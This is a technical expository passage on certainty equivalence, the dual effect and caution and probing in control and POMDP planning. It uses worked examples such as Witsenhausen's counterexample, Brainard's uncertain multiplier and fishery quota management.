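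This agreement depends on the initial mean. If the mean were 1 instead of 0, the most informative reading would come from pushing the state all the way back to a mean of 0. The certainty-equivalent action would push it only part of the way, because pushing is penalized. The optimal action would lie between these two, so certainty equivalence would fail.

Derpich and Yüksel also proved that a weaker condition than the theorem's is enough for certainty equivalence. The original definition of "no dual effect" considers every sequence of actions, including ones no sensible planner would take. Their condition requires the expected covariance to stay the same only across a set of policies that includes the certainty-equivalent policy and an optimal one.

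Their example is a sensor that is exact as long as the state stays within a distance $M$ of zero and noisy beyond it. Suppose a boat with this sensor starts within 1 metre of the line, and the current never moves it more than 2 metres in a step. A pilot who cancels 62% of the offset at each step will never be more than 4.24 metres from the line. If the sensor is exact up to that distance, this pilot always sees the true offset and achieves the full-information cost, which no policy with a worse sensor could beat. The original condition still fails, because a large enough shift by the pilot could carry the boat into the noisy region.

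To use the weaker condition, an engineer has to show that the set contains an optimal policy before knowing which policy is optimal. In the sensor example, the comparison with full information proves this, but there may be no similarly easy argument for other problems.

### When learning leaves the future cost unchanged

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, look at the question from the side of the future cost. Their model has no moving state. The planner chooses an input $u$ and observes

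$$y=\theta u+e$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed unknown number and $e$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the belief about $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$, its variance after the observation is

$$\frac{P}{1+Pu^2}$$

The planner gets no information from an input of zero and a lot from a large input of either sign. The dual effect is therefore present at every step, so Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition fails.

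In the simplest case, the planner's loss is the squared miss $(u-\theta)^2$, so it would set $u=\theta$ if it knew $\theta$. If its belief about $\theta$ has mean $m$ and variance $P$, the expected loss for the current step is $(u-m)^2+P$, which is lowest at the certainty-equivalent input $u=m$. Bellman's equation adds the expected future loss $J(m',P')$, where $m'$ and $P'$ are the mean and variance after the observation. Wang and colleagues point out that $u=m$ is still the best choice if this expected future loss is the same for every input.

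It can be the same because an observation changes the belief in two ways. It lowers the variance by $\eta$ and moves the mean by a random distance whose variance is also $\eta$. A larger input increases $\eta$. For $J=m^2+\lambda P$, the movement of the mean raises the expected value of $m^2$ by $\eta$, while the fall in variance lowers $\lambda P$ by $\lambda\eta$. At $\lambda=1$ these changes cancel, so the planner has no reason to move away from $u=m$. For a belief with $m=P=1$, the best input rises to about 1.20 at $\lambda=2$ and falls to about 0.86 at $\lambda=0.5$.

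For a general $J$, a small $\eta$ raises the expected future cost by $\tfrac12\eta\,\partial^2J/\partial m^2$ through the movement of the mean and lowers it by $\eta\,\partial J/\partial P$ through the fall in variance. These cancel at every belief when

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2J}{\partial m^2}$$

This is the heat equation, with the variance as time and the mean as position. Wang and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions $J$ that don't grow too fast, the expected future cost is independent of the input at every belief if and only if $J$ satisfies this equation. With an added condition on how $J$ behaves as the variance approaches zero, they also show that every solution is an average, $J(m,P)=\mathbb{E}[\phi(\theta)]$, where $\phi(\theta)$ is the future cost when $\theta$ is known.

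If $J$ is the true optimal future cost, this condition is very demanding, because it means that on average the planner will do as well later without knowing $\theta$ as it would knowing $\theta$. Even the two-decision version of the simplest case doesn't satisfy it. At the last decision the best input is $m$, with an expected cost of $P$, whereas a planner that knew $\theta$ would have zero cost. So at the earlier decision $J=P$, and the heat equation would require $1=0$. With $m=P=1$, choosing $u=m$ at both decisions gives an expected total cost of 1.50. Raising the earlier input to 1.20 makes the observation more informative and lowers the expected total to about 1.45.

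Certainty equivalence is therefore optimal at the last decision of this problem but not at the one before. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only one Bellman step with a given $J$. They note that a result for a whole policy would need certainty equivalence to be optimal at every stage. Their condition isn't necessary even at a single step, because the expected future cost may vary with the input and still be lowest at the certainty-equivalent one, as in Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample.

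An engineer may also use an approximation for $J$ because the true function is too hard to compute. If the engineer approximates the future cost by averaging the known-$\theta$ costs over the belief, as the QMDP rule does, the approximation satisfies the heat equation by construction. The planner will then choose $u=m$ no matter how valuable a more informative input would be.

### Planners that are averse to risk

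The mathematician Peter Whittle extended certainty equivalence to planners that dislike large costs more than an average would reflect. Such a planner minimises the expected value of $e^{sC/2}$, where $C$ is the quadratic cost and $s>0$ measures its aversion to risk. In the one-step problem without a shock, and with a Gaussian belief, the best action becomes

$$u=-\frac{m}{1+r(1-sP)}$$

provided that $sP<1$. If $sP$ is larger, the expected value is infinite for every action. The variance now affects the choice. With $m=2$, $P=2$, $r=1$ and $s=0.25$, the best shift is 1.33 metres instead of 1 metre.

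A form of certainty equivalence still holds, because 1.33 metres is what a pilot with full information would choose if the offset were 2.67 metres. The planner still applies the full-information rule to a single estimate, but one more pessimistic than the mean. The planner chooses this estimate by weighing how bad each state would be against how unlikely it is under the belief. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe a similar result for a decision-maker who suspects that the model is wrong. The optimisation step is the same as in Simon's and Theil's work, and only the forecasts change.

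### Two controllers who cannot share what they know

The LQG result also assumes that a single planner makes all the decisions and remembers everything it has observed and done. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this assumption matters, using a problem with two controllers. The initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller observes $x_0$ exactly and changes it to $x_1=x_0+u_1$. The second observes only $x_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, then subtracts a correction $u_2$. The total cost is $k^2u_1^2+(x_1-u_2)^2$, so the size of the second correction isn't itself penalized. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, but the second controller has no record of what the first observed or did.

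With full information, the earlier controller would do nothing and the later one would reduce the state to zero. The certainty-equivalent pair follows the same plan, except that the later controller subtracts its mean estimate of $x_1$ instead of $x_1$ itself. For Witsenhausen's classic values, $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$, the expected cost is about 0.96, and no other pair of linear rules does noticeably better.

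A nonlinear pair of controllers can cut the cost by more than half. The earlier controller moves the state to +5 if it starts positive and to −5 if it starts negative. The later controller can then tell almost without error which value the state has, and it removes the state almost completely. The earlier controller's moves add about 0.40 to the cost, and what remains of the state adds almost nothing. The earlier controller's action is useful mainly as a signal, which a single planner with a perfect memory would not need.

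For other values of $\sigma$ and $k$ the gap can be far larger. Mitter and Sahai showed that moving the state to the nearest point on an infinite, evenly spaced grid can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, they are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only when $k$ is at least a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma=5$ the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times Witsenhausen's value of $k$.

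Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, the earlier controller's optimal rule is too irregular to belong to any of the "tame" families of functions, which include every function definable by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Simple rules may still come very close to the optimal cost. Above the threshold, the optimal rules are linear but not certainty-equivalent, because the earlier controller should always shrink the state by some fraction, whereas with full information it would leave the state unchanged.

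## Ignoring the spread of the belief: overconfidence and lost caution

A single planner with a perfect memory can also go wrong, even if its belief is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. A mean-state planner's belief can be well calibrated at every step, because the planner updates it by Bayes' rule. The planner becomes overconfident when it then values its plan as if the variance of the belief were zero. In many problems, this leads it to expect to do better than it will and to skip precautions that the variance would justify.

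### What the planner expects and what it gets

Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ in the full-information problem, $m$ the mean of the belief $b$, and $V^*(b)$ the best expected return that any planner can get without seeing the state. A mean-state planner expects a return of $V(m)$. If $V$ is concave, which means that its graph bends downwards like a hill, this expectation is never too low:

$$V(m)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V(s)]\;\ge\;V^*(b)$$

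The left-hand inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. A concave function never rises above a straight line that touches it at $m$, so $V(s)\le V(m)+k(s-m)$ for every $s$, where $k$ is the slope of the line. Since $s-m$ averages to zero over the belief, averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[V(s)]\le V(m)$.

The right-hand inequality holds for any shape of $V$. A planner that can observe the state could still follow any rule for choosing actions from observations, by simulating observations with the right probabilities and choosing actions from those alone. The rule's expected return from state $s$ therefore can't exceed $V(s)$, and its average return over the belief can't exceed $\mathbb{E}[V(s)]$. This bound also applies to the best rule, and QMDP's upper bound on value follows from a similar comparison.

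With costs in place of rewards, the order is reversed. For the pilot with one quadratic decision left and a mean offset of 2 metres, the mean-state forecast was 4 and the best possible cost was 6. If someone told the pilot the true offset before the shift, the cost would average 5. That average is higher than the forecast of 4 because the cost rises faster the further the boat is from the line, so larger offsets add more cost than smaller ones save. The cost rises from 5 to 6 when the pilot doesn't know the true offset and has to choose one shift for all the possible offsets.

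The mean-state planner still chooses the best shift, as it always does in an LQG problem, so its low forecast does no harm until it has to compare steering with another option. Suppose a tug offers to tow the boat at a cost of 4 per step, which means the problem is no longer linear and quadratic. On the long voyage, steering costs the pilot 5.24 per step on average, so the pilot should accept. The mean-state planner forecasts only 3.24, so it wrongly refuses.

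Overconfidence can also arise without curvature. In the box game, $V$ is 10 in every state, so $V(m)$ and $\mathbb{E}[V(s)]$ are both 10, but the mean-state planner gets −20.

If $V$ is convex, the left-hand inequality reverses and the planner can be too pessimistic. Suppose a mine's owner believes that the price of its ore is equally likely to be 60 or 140. Digging the ore out costs 100. The owner can sell the mine today for 5, or keep it and learn the price before deciding whether to dig. With full information, the owner would sell the mine if the price were 60 and keep it if the price were 140, so $V(s)=\max(5,\,s-100)$. At the mean price of 100, $V(m)=5$ and a mean-state owner sells. But keeping the mine is worth $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times40=20$, because the owner can leave the ore in the ground if the price is low. The average of $V$ over the two prices is 22.5, so the right-hand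 inequality still holds, but $V(m)$ is now below both of the other values.

### Keeping back from a cliff

Caution means changing an action because the present belief is spread out. Suppose a robot has to choose how far to stay from the edge of a cliff. A margin of $u$ costs $u$ in lost time, and a fall costs 100. The robot's position error $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the robot falls if the error exceeds the margin. The expected cost is

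$$u+100\,\Pr(Z>u)$$

The mean error is zero. A robot with no error needs no margin, so the mean-state planner chooses $u=0$ and forecasts a cost of 0. But the error is positive half the time, and the true expected cost is 50.

The best margin is where the derivative of the expected cost is zero. Widening the margin slightly costs 1 per unit and reduces the expected cost of falling by 100 times the normal density at $u$, so the two balance where the density is 0.01, at $u\approx2.7$. The robot then falls with a probability of about 0.3%, and the expected cost is about 3.05. If the robot could see its error, it would keep exactly the margin it needed, at an average cost of about 0.40.

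A better sensor doesn't help the mean-state planner. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the best margin to about 0.35 and the best expected cost to 0.37. But a margin of zero still has an expected cost of 50, because half of the possible errors take the robot over the edge, however small they are.

At the other extreme, uncertainty can become too large for caution to be worthwhile. The best margin grows with the standard deviation until both are about 24, then shrinks. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 40, the best margin is zero again, because any margin wide enough to prevent many falls would lose more than it saved by preventing them.

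### An uncertain response to the action

A planner may also be unsure how strongly the world will respond to what it does. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this problem for economic policy and found that the best policy could differ significantly from the best policy under certainty. In a simple version, a policymaker wants an outcome of 10. An action of size $u$ produces an outcome of $bu$, where the multiplier $b$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss is the squared miss, and its expected value is

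$$\mathbb{E}\big[(10-bu)^2\big]=(10-u)^2+0.25\,u^2$$

A mean-state planner sets $b=1$, chooses $u=10$ and expects to lose nothing. The outcome does average 10, but its standard deviation is 5, so the expected loss is 25. The optimum is $u=8$. The outcome then falls 2 short of the target on average, which adds 4 to the loss, but its variance drops from 25 to 16, so the total is 20. For a target $T$ and a multiplier with mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best action is

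$$u=\frac{\bar b\,T}{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}$$

The loss is quadratic, as it was for the boat, but the mean-state planner's choice doesn't minimize expected loss here. The pilot's shift changed the boat's expected position without changing the variance. In Brainard's problem, the unknown is multiplied by the policymaker's action, so a stronger action makes the outcome more variable.

Acting on the mean adds much less loss here when the spread is small. If $v$ is the variance of the multiplier, the mean-state planner loses $100v$ and the optimal planner loses $100v/(1+v)$. The difference is $100v^2/(1+v)$, which is 5 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.1. In the cliff example, by contrast, reducing the spread did not reduce the loss from a zero margin.

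For this one decision, the optimum is the same whether $b$ is a fixed number the planner doesn't know or a shock that arrives after the action, but the distinction affects which planners make the mistake. If $b$ is a shock, a certainty-equivalent planner that keeps future shocks random will choose 8, and only one that replaces them with their means will choose 10.

Central bankers know that uncertainty can be a reason for caution. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, quotes Alan Blinder's observation that uncertainty about the model may lead policymakers to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". The Banque de France cites a similar remark by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, who recommended starting with a smaller dose when a medicine's potency is unknown.

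### When uncertainty calls for a bolder action

Doing less is the right response to an uncertain multiplier, but it isn't a general rule. Suppose the reward $R(x,u)$ is a smooth function of an unknown $x$ and a single action $u$. Let $u_0$ be the best action when $x$ equals its mean $m$, and let $P$ be the variance of $x$. The planner should choose $u$ so that the marginal reward $R_u$, the extra reward from a little more action, averages zero over the belief. When $P$ is small, this gives

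$$u^*\approx u_0-\frac{P}{2}\,\frac{R_{uxx}}{R_{uu}}$$

The subscripts denote derivatives, evaluated at $m$ and $u_0$. Since $R_{uu}$ is negative at a maximum, the direction of the change depends on the sign of $R_{uxx}$, the curvature of the marginal reward in $x$. The planner should do more than it would at the mean if the marginal reward is convex in $x$, and less if it is concave. If the marginal reward is linear in $x$, as in the boat problem, the variance doesn't change the best action. In Brainard's example the formula gives a cut of 2.5, close to the true cut of 2 even though the variance is not very small.

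With several decisions, uncertainty about the future can also make early action more urgent. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, modelled the gap $y_t$ between a country's actual and target national income as

$$y_{t+1}=a_ty_t+b_tg_t+c_t$$

where $g_t$ is government spending to stabilise the economy. The cost is quadratic in the gap and in the spending, and $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ take new random values each period. Shupp varied one source of uncertainty at a time. If only $c_t$ is uncertain, the government should act as if it equalled its mean. An uncertain $b_t$ calls for a weaker response, as in Brainard's problem, but an uncertain $a_t$ calls for a stronger one. Any gap left at the end of this period will meet an unpredictable multiplier in the next, so a larger gap now means a more variable gap later. Closing more of it early reduces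 that variance.

In the boat example, suppose an eddy multiplies the boat's offset by a random factor with mean 1 at each step, before the pilot's shift takes effect. With two shifts left and no uncertainty about the factor, the pilot should cancel 60% of the offset now. The best fraction rises to 64% if the factor has a standard deviation of 0.5, and to 71% if the standard deviation is 1. The last shift should still cancel 50%, because no later eddy will magnify what remains. The factors are shocks and not part of the hidden state, so the pilot would miss the need for a larger correction only by replacing the future factors with their means.

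Shupp's result doesn't require the correlations between random coefficients that economists after Brainard had used to explain bolder policies. In a second model, of wage and price controls, the loss also depends on the product of the state and the action. In that model, even uncertainty about the policy multiplier justifies a stronger response for some plausible weights.

### Setting fishing quotas from uncertain surveys

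Fishery managers have to set catch quotas without knowing how many fish there are. Their problem resembles the cliff in some ways, because catching too few fish only delays income, while catching too many can wipe out the stock.

If managers could count the fish exactly, the best policy would often be *constant escapement*, in which they aim to leave the same number of fish in the sea each year. Boats may catch any excess above this target, and the fishery closes if the stock is below it. In a standard model of population growth, the target is half the carrying capacity (the largest population the environment can support), with a small adjustment when future income counts for less. William Reed proved in 1979 that, under fairly general conditions, random growth does not change the target, so managers can replace future growth shocks with their means. But Reed assumed that they see the current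 stock exactly before setting the quota.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, tested what happens without that assumption. They simulated a fish stock 100 times under each of three rules. The first applied constant escapement to the latest survey as if it were exact. The second imitated common practice by setting the quota at 80% of what a maximum-sustainable-yield rule would allow for the measured stock. The third was a POMDP planner, which kept a belief about the stock and accounted for survey error when planning. Population growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 15%, and the survey error had a standard deviation of 0, 10 or 15%. All three rules used the true population model.

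With exact surveys, constant escapement and the POMDP planner performed almost identically. As the survey error grew, constant escapement did much worse, and many of its simulated stocks went extinct. At 15% error it left fewer fish and earned less than the 80% rule. The POMDP planner kept the average stock near its most productive size and earned about as much as constant escapement had earned with exact surveys. Real survey errors may be larger than any in this test, since Memarzadeh and Boettiger cite an average estimate of about 36%.

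They attribute the collapses to the different consequences of over- and underestimates. After an underestimate, managers catch too little, and the stock can make up the difference the next year. After a run of overestimates, constant escapement can remove so many fish that the stock doesn't recover. Assuming too large a survey error also had little effect on the POMDP planner's performance. When the planner assumed a 15% error and the surveys were exact, its results stayed close to those of constant escapement, the optimal rule in that case.

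This experiment doesn't measure how much is lost by mean-state planning, though, because the constant-escapement rule doesn't use a belief at all. Memarzadeh and Boettiger give an example in which four annual surveys put the stock at 51, 54, 49 and 51% of carrying capacity, and the fifth reports 75%. With a target of 50%, constant escapement allows a catch of 25%. If a mean-state planner gave equal weight to the new survey and to a prediction of 51%, its mean would be 63% and its quota 13%. Much of the reduction in quota would therefore come from using the earlier surveys, without any caution. Measuring how much the POMDP planner gained from caution would have required a fourth rule that applied constant escapement to the mean of the belief.

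Hill reports in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* that Memarzadeh, Boettiger, Gregory Britten and Boris Worm extended the work to 109 real fish populations in 2019. They estimated growth and mortality from historical data and projected each population forward under different ways of setting quotas. In these projections, an average of 55% of stocks recovered by the middle of the century under current practices, compared with 85% under POMDP planning. Britten told Hill that most of the improvement came from avoiding population collapses. Because the comparison is with the rules managers use now, this gap too may reflect both better estimation and more caution. The recoveries were simulated, and no fishery in the comparison was actually managed by a POMDP planner.

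Memarzadeh and Boettiger also compared the three rules' recommendations with the historical catches of two stocks, Argentine hake and European plaice. When the hake showed a small recovery in 1995, constant escapement would have raised the quota immediately, while the POMDP planner would have been slower to raise it. In the mid-1980s, constant escapement would have doubled the plaice quota, while the POMDP planner would have allowed only a modest increase. Fishers almost always took more than any of the three rules recommended, so planning errors can't fully explain the overfishing of these stocks.

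### Why some models recommend larger catches

Earlier studies reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Clark and Kirkwood's *On uncertain renewable resource stocks* (1986) used a Bayesian model in which the manager knows exactly how many fish remained after the last season but not how many there are after a year of random growth. For some expected stock sizes, the best quota was larger than constant escapement would allow. In rare cases, the optimal policy was to fish the population to extinction.

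Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, added errors in the survey and in the enforcement of quotas. In their base model, the carrying capacity is 100, and a manager with no uncertainty should close the fishery when the stock is below 47.5. When the survey can be wrong by up to 50% in either direction and the other uncertainties are small, the manager should close it only when the survey reading is below about 30. Above that, the manager should allow a catch of roughly seven more fish for every ten more in the survey reading. The catch at a reading of 60 is then about 21, more than the 12.5 allowed under the no-uncertainty rule, but at a reading of 150 it is about 84, less than the 102.5 allowed under that rule.

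The larger catches at low readings have the same cause as the value of keeping the mine. Suppose the survey reads 45. The best quota is positive if the true stock is above 47.5 and zero if it is anywhere below, because a quota can't be negative. The best quota, averaged over the possible stocks, is therefore above zero. Sethi and colleagues show that the closure point falls if the marginal value of the first fish caught is convex in the size of the stock, which is the condition given above for bolder action. They could not prove this convexity for their model and relied on numerical solutions. They also could not determine analytically in which direction future survey errors might shift the closure point.

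Part of the increase comes from how the stock is estimated from the reading, not from planning under uncertainty. Sethi and colleagues model the reading as the true stock multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so they treat the stock as the reading divided by that factor. The average of one over the factor is about 1.10. If the manager has no other information about the stock, a reading of 45 implies an average stock of about 49, which is already above the closure point of 47.5. A mean-state planner that made this correction would also open the fishery.

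The optimal policy, which catches more at low and middling readings, was also safer. Sethi and colleagues compared it with the best constant-escapement policy over 50 years. When all the errors were at most 10%, both policies earned 502 and neither led to extinction. When growth, surveys and enforcement could all be off by up to 50%, the best constant-escapement policy aimed to leave 69 fish, well above the no-uncertainty target, yet the population died out in 57% of cases and the policy earned 306. The optimal policy earned 433 with no extinctions. Most of the danger came from very high readings, because constant escapement then sets very large quotas. A manager who adds one fixed safety margin to the target can therefore be too cautious at some readings and not cautious enough at others.

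Memarzadeh and Boettiger attribute the conflict to simplifications in the earlier models. In Clark and Kirkwood's model, the manager learns the exact stock after every season, so errors never accumulate from one year to the next. In Sethi and colleagues' model, the manager relies only on the latest survey. Sethi and colleagues chose this assumption to keep their results comparable with earlier work and the calculation manageable, and they noted that a manager who used past surveys could expect to do better.

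When Memarzadeh and Boettiger solved the problem with a full belief, the quota for a given reading depended on what the planner had previously believed. A planner that had expected a stock of about a quarter of the carrying capacity always allowed a smaller catch than constant escapement, while one that had expected about three quarters allowed the same catch or a larger one. When the reading roughly matched what the planner expected, the quota was about the same as without uncertainty, or slightly lower. They concluded that greater uncertainty reduces the best catch under most conditions, but not all.

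This explains much of the conflict, but it doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong under their own assumptions. It also measures boldness against the latest survey. If a planner expected a large stock and then gets a low reading, the mean of its belief lies above the reading, so even a planner that ignored the variance would allow more fishing than constant escapement does. Strictly, caution is the change in the quota when the variance grows and the mean stays fixed, and the comparison doesn't separate that change from the effect of a shift in the mean.

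In their later review, *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, Williams and Brown (2022) accept the case for POMDP methods but don't settle this point. They cite the fishery work by Memarzadeh, Boettiger and their colleagues as evidence that rules which assume perfect measurement can cause collapses and that POMDP planning can avoid them. They also list the model of Sethi and colleagues as a POMDP application, although its manager doesn't carry a belief from year to year.

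The simulations by Memarzadeh and Boettiger assume that surveys are right on average, which may be too optimistic. According to ECO Magazine's *Current Fish Stock Assessment Models Overestimate Productivity and Recovery Trajectory*, Edgar and colleagues analysed 230 fish stocks and found that assessments had often overestimated both the number of fish and the speed of recovery. The errors were worst for stocks that overfishing had already depleted, and some of these kept declining while officials classed them as recovered. A planner that accounts fully for the variance of its belief can still set quotas too high if the belief's mean is too high.

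## Ignoring future information: why the planner does not look

A fishery manager who distrusts this year's survey can set a smaller quota, or pay for a second survey before setting it. The second survey helps only because the quota can depend on its result. A certainty-equivalent planner has no reason to pay for the second survey, because it acts as if its estimate were exact.

### What an observation is worth

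The value of information is the gain in expected return from being able to act on an observation. Bellman's equation for beliefs shows where the gain comes from. Let $b^-$ be the belief that the planner predicts after taking action $a$, before the sensor reports. The value of the reading is

$$\sum_z\Pr(z\mid b,a)\,V^*(\tau(b,a,z))-V^*(b^-)$$

The first term is the planner's expected value if it sees the reading before its next decision, and the second is its expected value if it must act without it. The updated beliefs average to $b^-$ over the possible readings, and the expected return of any one plan is linear in the belief. So if the same plan is best after every possible reading, the two terms are equal and the reading has no value. If no single plan is best after every reading, the planner gains by choosing after seeing the reading. The difference is never negative, because $V^*$ is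 convex.

In the box game, a right guess pays 10 and a wrong one costs 20, so at even odds the best choice without more information is to leave with nothing. A planner that knows where the prize is gets 10, so a look is worth 10 and costs 1. If the planner favours one box with a probability $p$ above two thirds, opening that box has an expected return of $30p-20$, and a look is worth $30(1-p)$. Looking is therefore worthwhile until $p$ reaches about 0.97. Learning the boxes' colours would be worth nothing at any $p$, unless colour was related to where the prize is.

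A certainty-equivalent planner in effect does this calculation with all the probability on one state. No reading can change such a belief, so every reading has zero value. The same result follows from the full-information problem, where the best action scores $V(s)$ and a sensing action with penalty $c$ that does not change the state scores $V(s)-c$. This is why the mean-state planner in the box game opened a box without looking first.

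Bozkurt and colleagues conclude more generally that if an agent can give up some reward to learn the true state before it acts, a certainty-equivalent policy will never do so, and a policy that occasionally does may perform better. The same argument applies if the planner uses the mode or any other single-state estimate instead of the mean. The planner still updates its belief correctly from readings it gets without giving up reward.

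### Paying for an inspection

Suppose a technician has to report the value of a hidden quantity at every step. The quantity changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance 1. The loss is the squared error of the report. Before reporting, the technician can do an inspection that reveals the exact value but adds 8 to the loss.

Without an inspection, the best report is the mean of the belief, which is the last value the technician saw. Its expected loss is the variance of the belief. If the technician inspects every fourth step, the expected losses in each cycle are 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the price of the inspection, the cycle costs 14, or 3.5 per step. For an inspection every $n$ steps, the average is

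$$\frac{8}{n}+\frac{n-1}{2}$$

which is 3.67 for $n=3$ and 3.6 for $n=5$, so four is the best interval.

A mean-state planner never inspects. It solves the full-information problem, in which the technician always sees the quantity and reports it without loss, so an inspection only adds 8 to the cost. If the technician knows the value at the first step and never inspects, the expected loss starts at 0 and rises by 1 each step, averaging 49.5 over 100 steps and 499.5 over 1,000. Even if an inspection cost 800, inspecting every 40 steps would keep the average cost, including inspections, at 39.5 however long the run. So for any finite inspection cost, never inspecting is the wrong policy in a long enough run.

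All of this loss comes from failing to look. The planner's reports are the best possible given what it has seen, and a more cautious report would be worse.

The example also shows why the value of an inspection can't be judged from one step. At the fourth step the variance would be 4, so inspecting costs 8 and saves only 4 on that step's report. It is still worthwhile because it also improves the later reports. A technician who counted only the current report would wait until the variance reached 8, at an average cost of 4.5 per step.

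### Probing and caution

Most actions, such as turning a boat's rudder or setting a central bank's interest rate, change the state and can also change what the next measurement reveals. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces this idea to Feldbaum's work on dual control. Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer it towards the objective and also disturb it to learn how to control it better later. Dynamic programming gives the best compromise in principle, but the computation is generally intractable. According to Corva, control theorists responded by asking when disturbing the process gains nothing, which led to Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem.

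Probing means changing an action to learn something useful for later decisions, so it has no value when only one decision is left. Caution can still matter then, because it is a response to the uncertainty the planner has now.

Caution and gathering information sometimes lead to the same action. A driver in fog slows down because a mistake at high speed would be worse, and slowing down also gives the driver more time to see the road.

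When the multiplier is uncertain, caution makes the best action smaller, while the value of learning makes it larger. In the example based on Brainard's analysis, the multiplier had a variance of 0.25, and caution reduced the best action from 10 to 8. Suppose the same multiplier will apply to a second decision, and the policymaker measures the first outcome with an error whose variance is 25. A larger first action makes the effect of the multiplier easier to distinguish from the error. An action of 8 leaves the multiplier with a variance of 0.15, and an action of 10 leaves it with 0.125. Because 8 minimises the current expected loss, going slightly above it barely raises that loss, while the better measurement lowers the expected loss of the second decision. The best first action is therefore larger than 8.

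A planner that is cautious but never probes can stop acting and so stop learning. Control theorists call this *turn-off*. Suppose a pump is either working or jammed, and each night it switches condition with probability 0.05. Running it for a day earns 10 if it works and loses 20 if it is jammed, and either way the operator learns its condition that day. Leaving it off earns nothing and gives the operator no information about its condition.

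A cautious operator who looks only at the current day's expected reward runs the pump when the probability that it works is above two thirds. The day after a jam, that probability is 0.05. It then rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds it. The operator therefore never runs the pump again after the first jam, although the pump will be working about half the time. An operator who acts on the most likely condition makes the same mistake.

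The operator does better by trying the pump again ten days after each jam. The probability that it works is then about 0.33, so the operator expects to lose about 10 on the day of the trial. But if the pump works, the operator can keep running it until the next jam, which comes after 20 more days on average, and expects to earn 170 by doing so. This policy earns about 2.7 per day in the long run.

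### How an action can change what a sensor reveals

The simplest way to affect a measurement is to control the sensor. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) gives the controller one set of actions for steering the system between measurements and another for triggering a measurement or adjusting the sensor. A certainty-equivalent planner would not use the second set if doing so carried any penalty.

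An action can also move the system to a place where the sensor works better. Corva studies this case in the language of active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Part of that quantity is *epistemic value*, the amount by which the agent expects its next observation to reduce its uncertainty. For a single state variable with predicted variance $P^-$ and a sensor error of variance $N$, when the sensor reads the state directly, the epistemic value is

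$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{P^-+N}{N}$$

In a linear-Gaussian system, an action shifts only the predicted mean, and epistemic value doesn't depend on that mean. Every action therefore has the same epistemic value, so the agent has no reason to explore. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that this holds for every policy and planning horizon. Corva points out that their result restates the absence of a dual effect.

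Corva restores the incentive by letting the sensor's error depend on the state. In the example, the predicted variance is 2 and the error variance is $1+x^2$ at position $x$. An action that leaves the predicted position at 0 has an epistemic value of about 0.55 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), while one that moves it to 2 has a value of about 0.17 nats, because the error variance there is 5. These figures use the error variance at the predicted position, which is an approximation when the position is uncertain.

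Epistemic value differs from the value of information, though, because it counts any reduction in uncertainty, even one that no later decision can use. In the box game, learning which of two boxes holds the prize gives 0.69 nats. Learning the boxes' colour, when eight colours are equally likely, gives 2.08 nats, even if the colour has nothing to do with the prize. An agent that maximised epistemic value alone would check the colour first. Expected free energy also includes a term that rewards preferred observations. This term discourages such choices, but the agent can still give up some reward for information it will never use.

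### When a weak action gives a weak reading

In some systems, the strength of the reading depends on the strength of the action. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, mention electronic circuits, robots that learn about objects by touching them, and quantum systems. They keep the rest of the LQG problem but replace the sensor with

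$$y_t=(C_0+C_1u_t)\,x_t+z_t$$

where $z_t$ is the sensor's error. They call these observations *bilinear*, because the reading contains the product of the action and the state. The controller has to choose $u_t$ before it sees $y_t$. A Kalman filter still gives the exact belief, but the variance of that belief now depends on the actions.

Suppose the boat has such a sensor with $C_0=0$ and $C_1=1$, so a reading is the shift multiplied by the offset before the shift, plus an error of variance 1. Two shifts remain, the mean offset is zero and the variance of the belief is 4. The certainty-equivalent pilot believes that the boat is on the line and doesn't shift it. The reading is then pure noise. The part of the expected cost that depends on the first shift $u$ is

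$$2.5u^2+\frac{0.5}{u^2+0.25}$$

The first term is the penalty for moving the boat off its estimated best position, and the second is the later cost of not knowing where it is. At $u=0$ the sum is 2, which is a local maximum, so the pilot should shift the boat. The best shift is 0.44 metres in either direction, which lowers the sum to about 1.61. If the current has a variance of 2, the total expected cost falls from 18 to 17.6.

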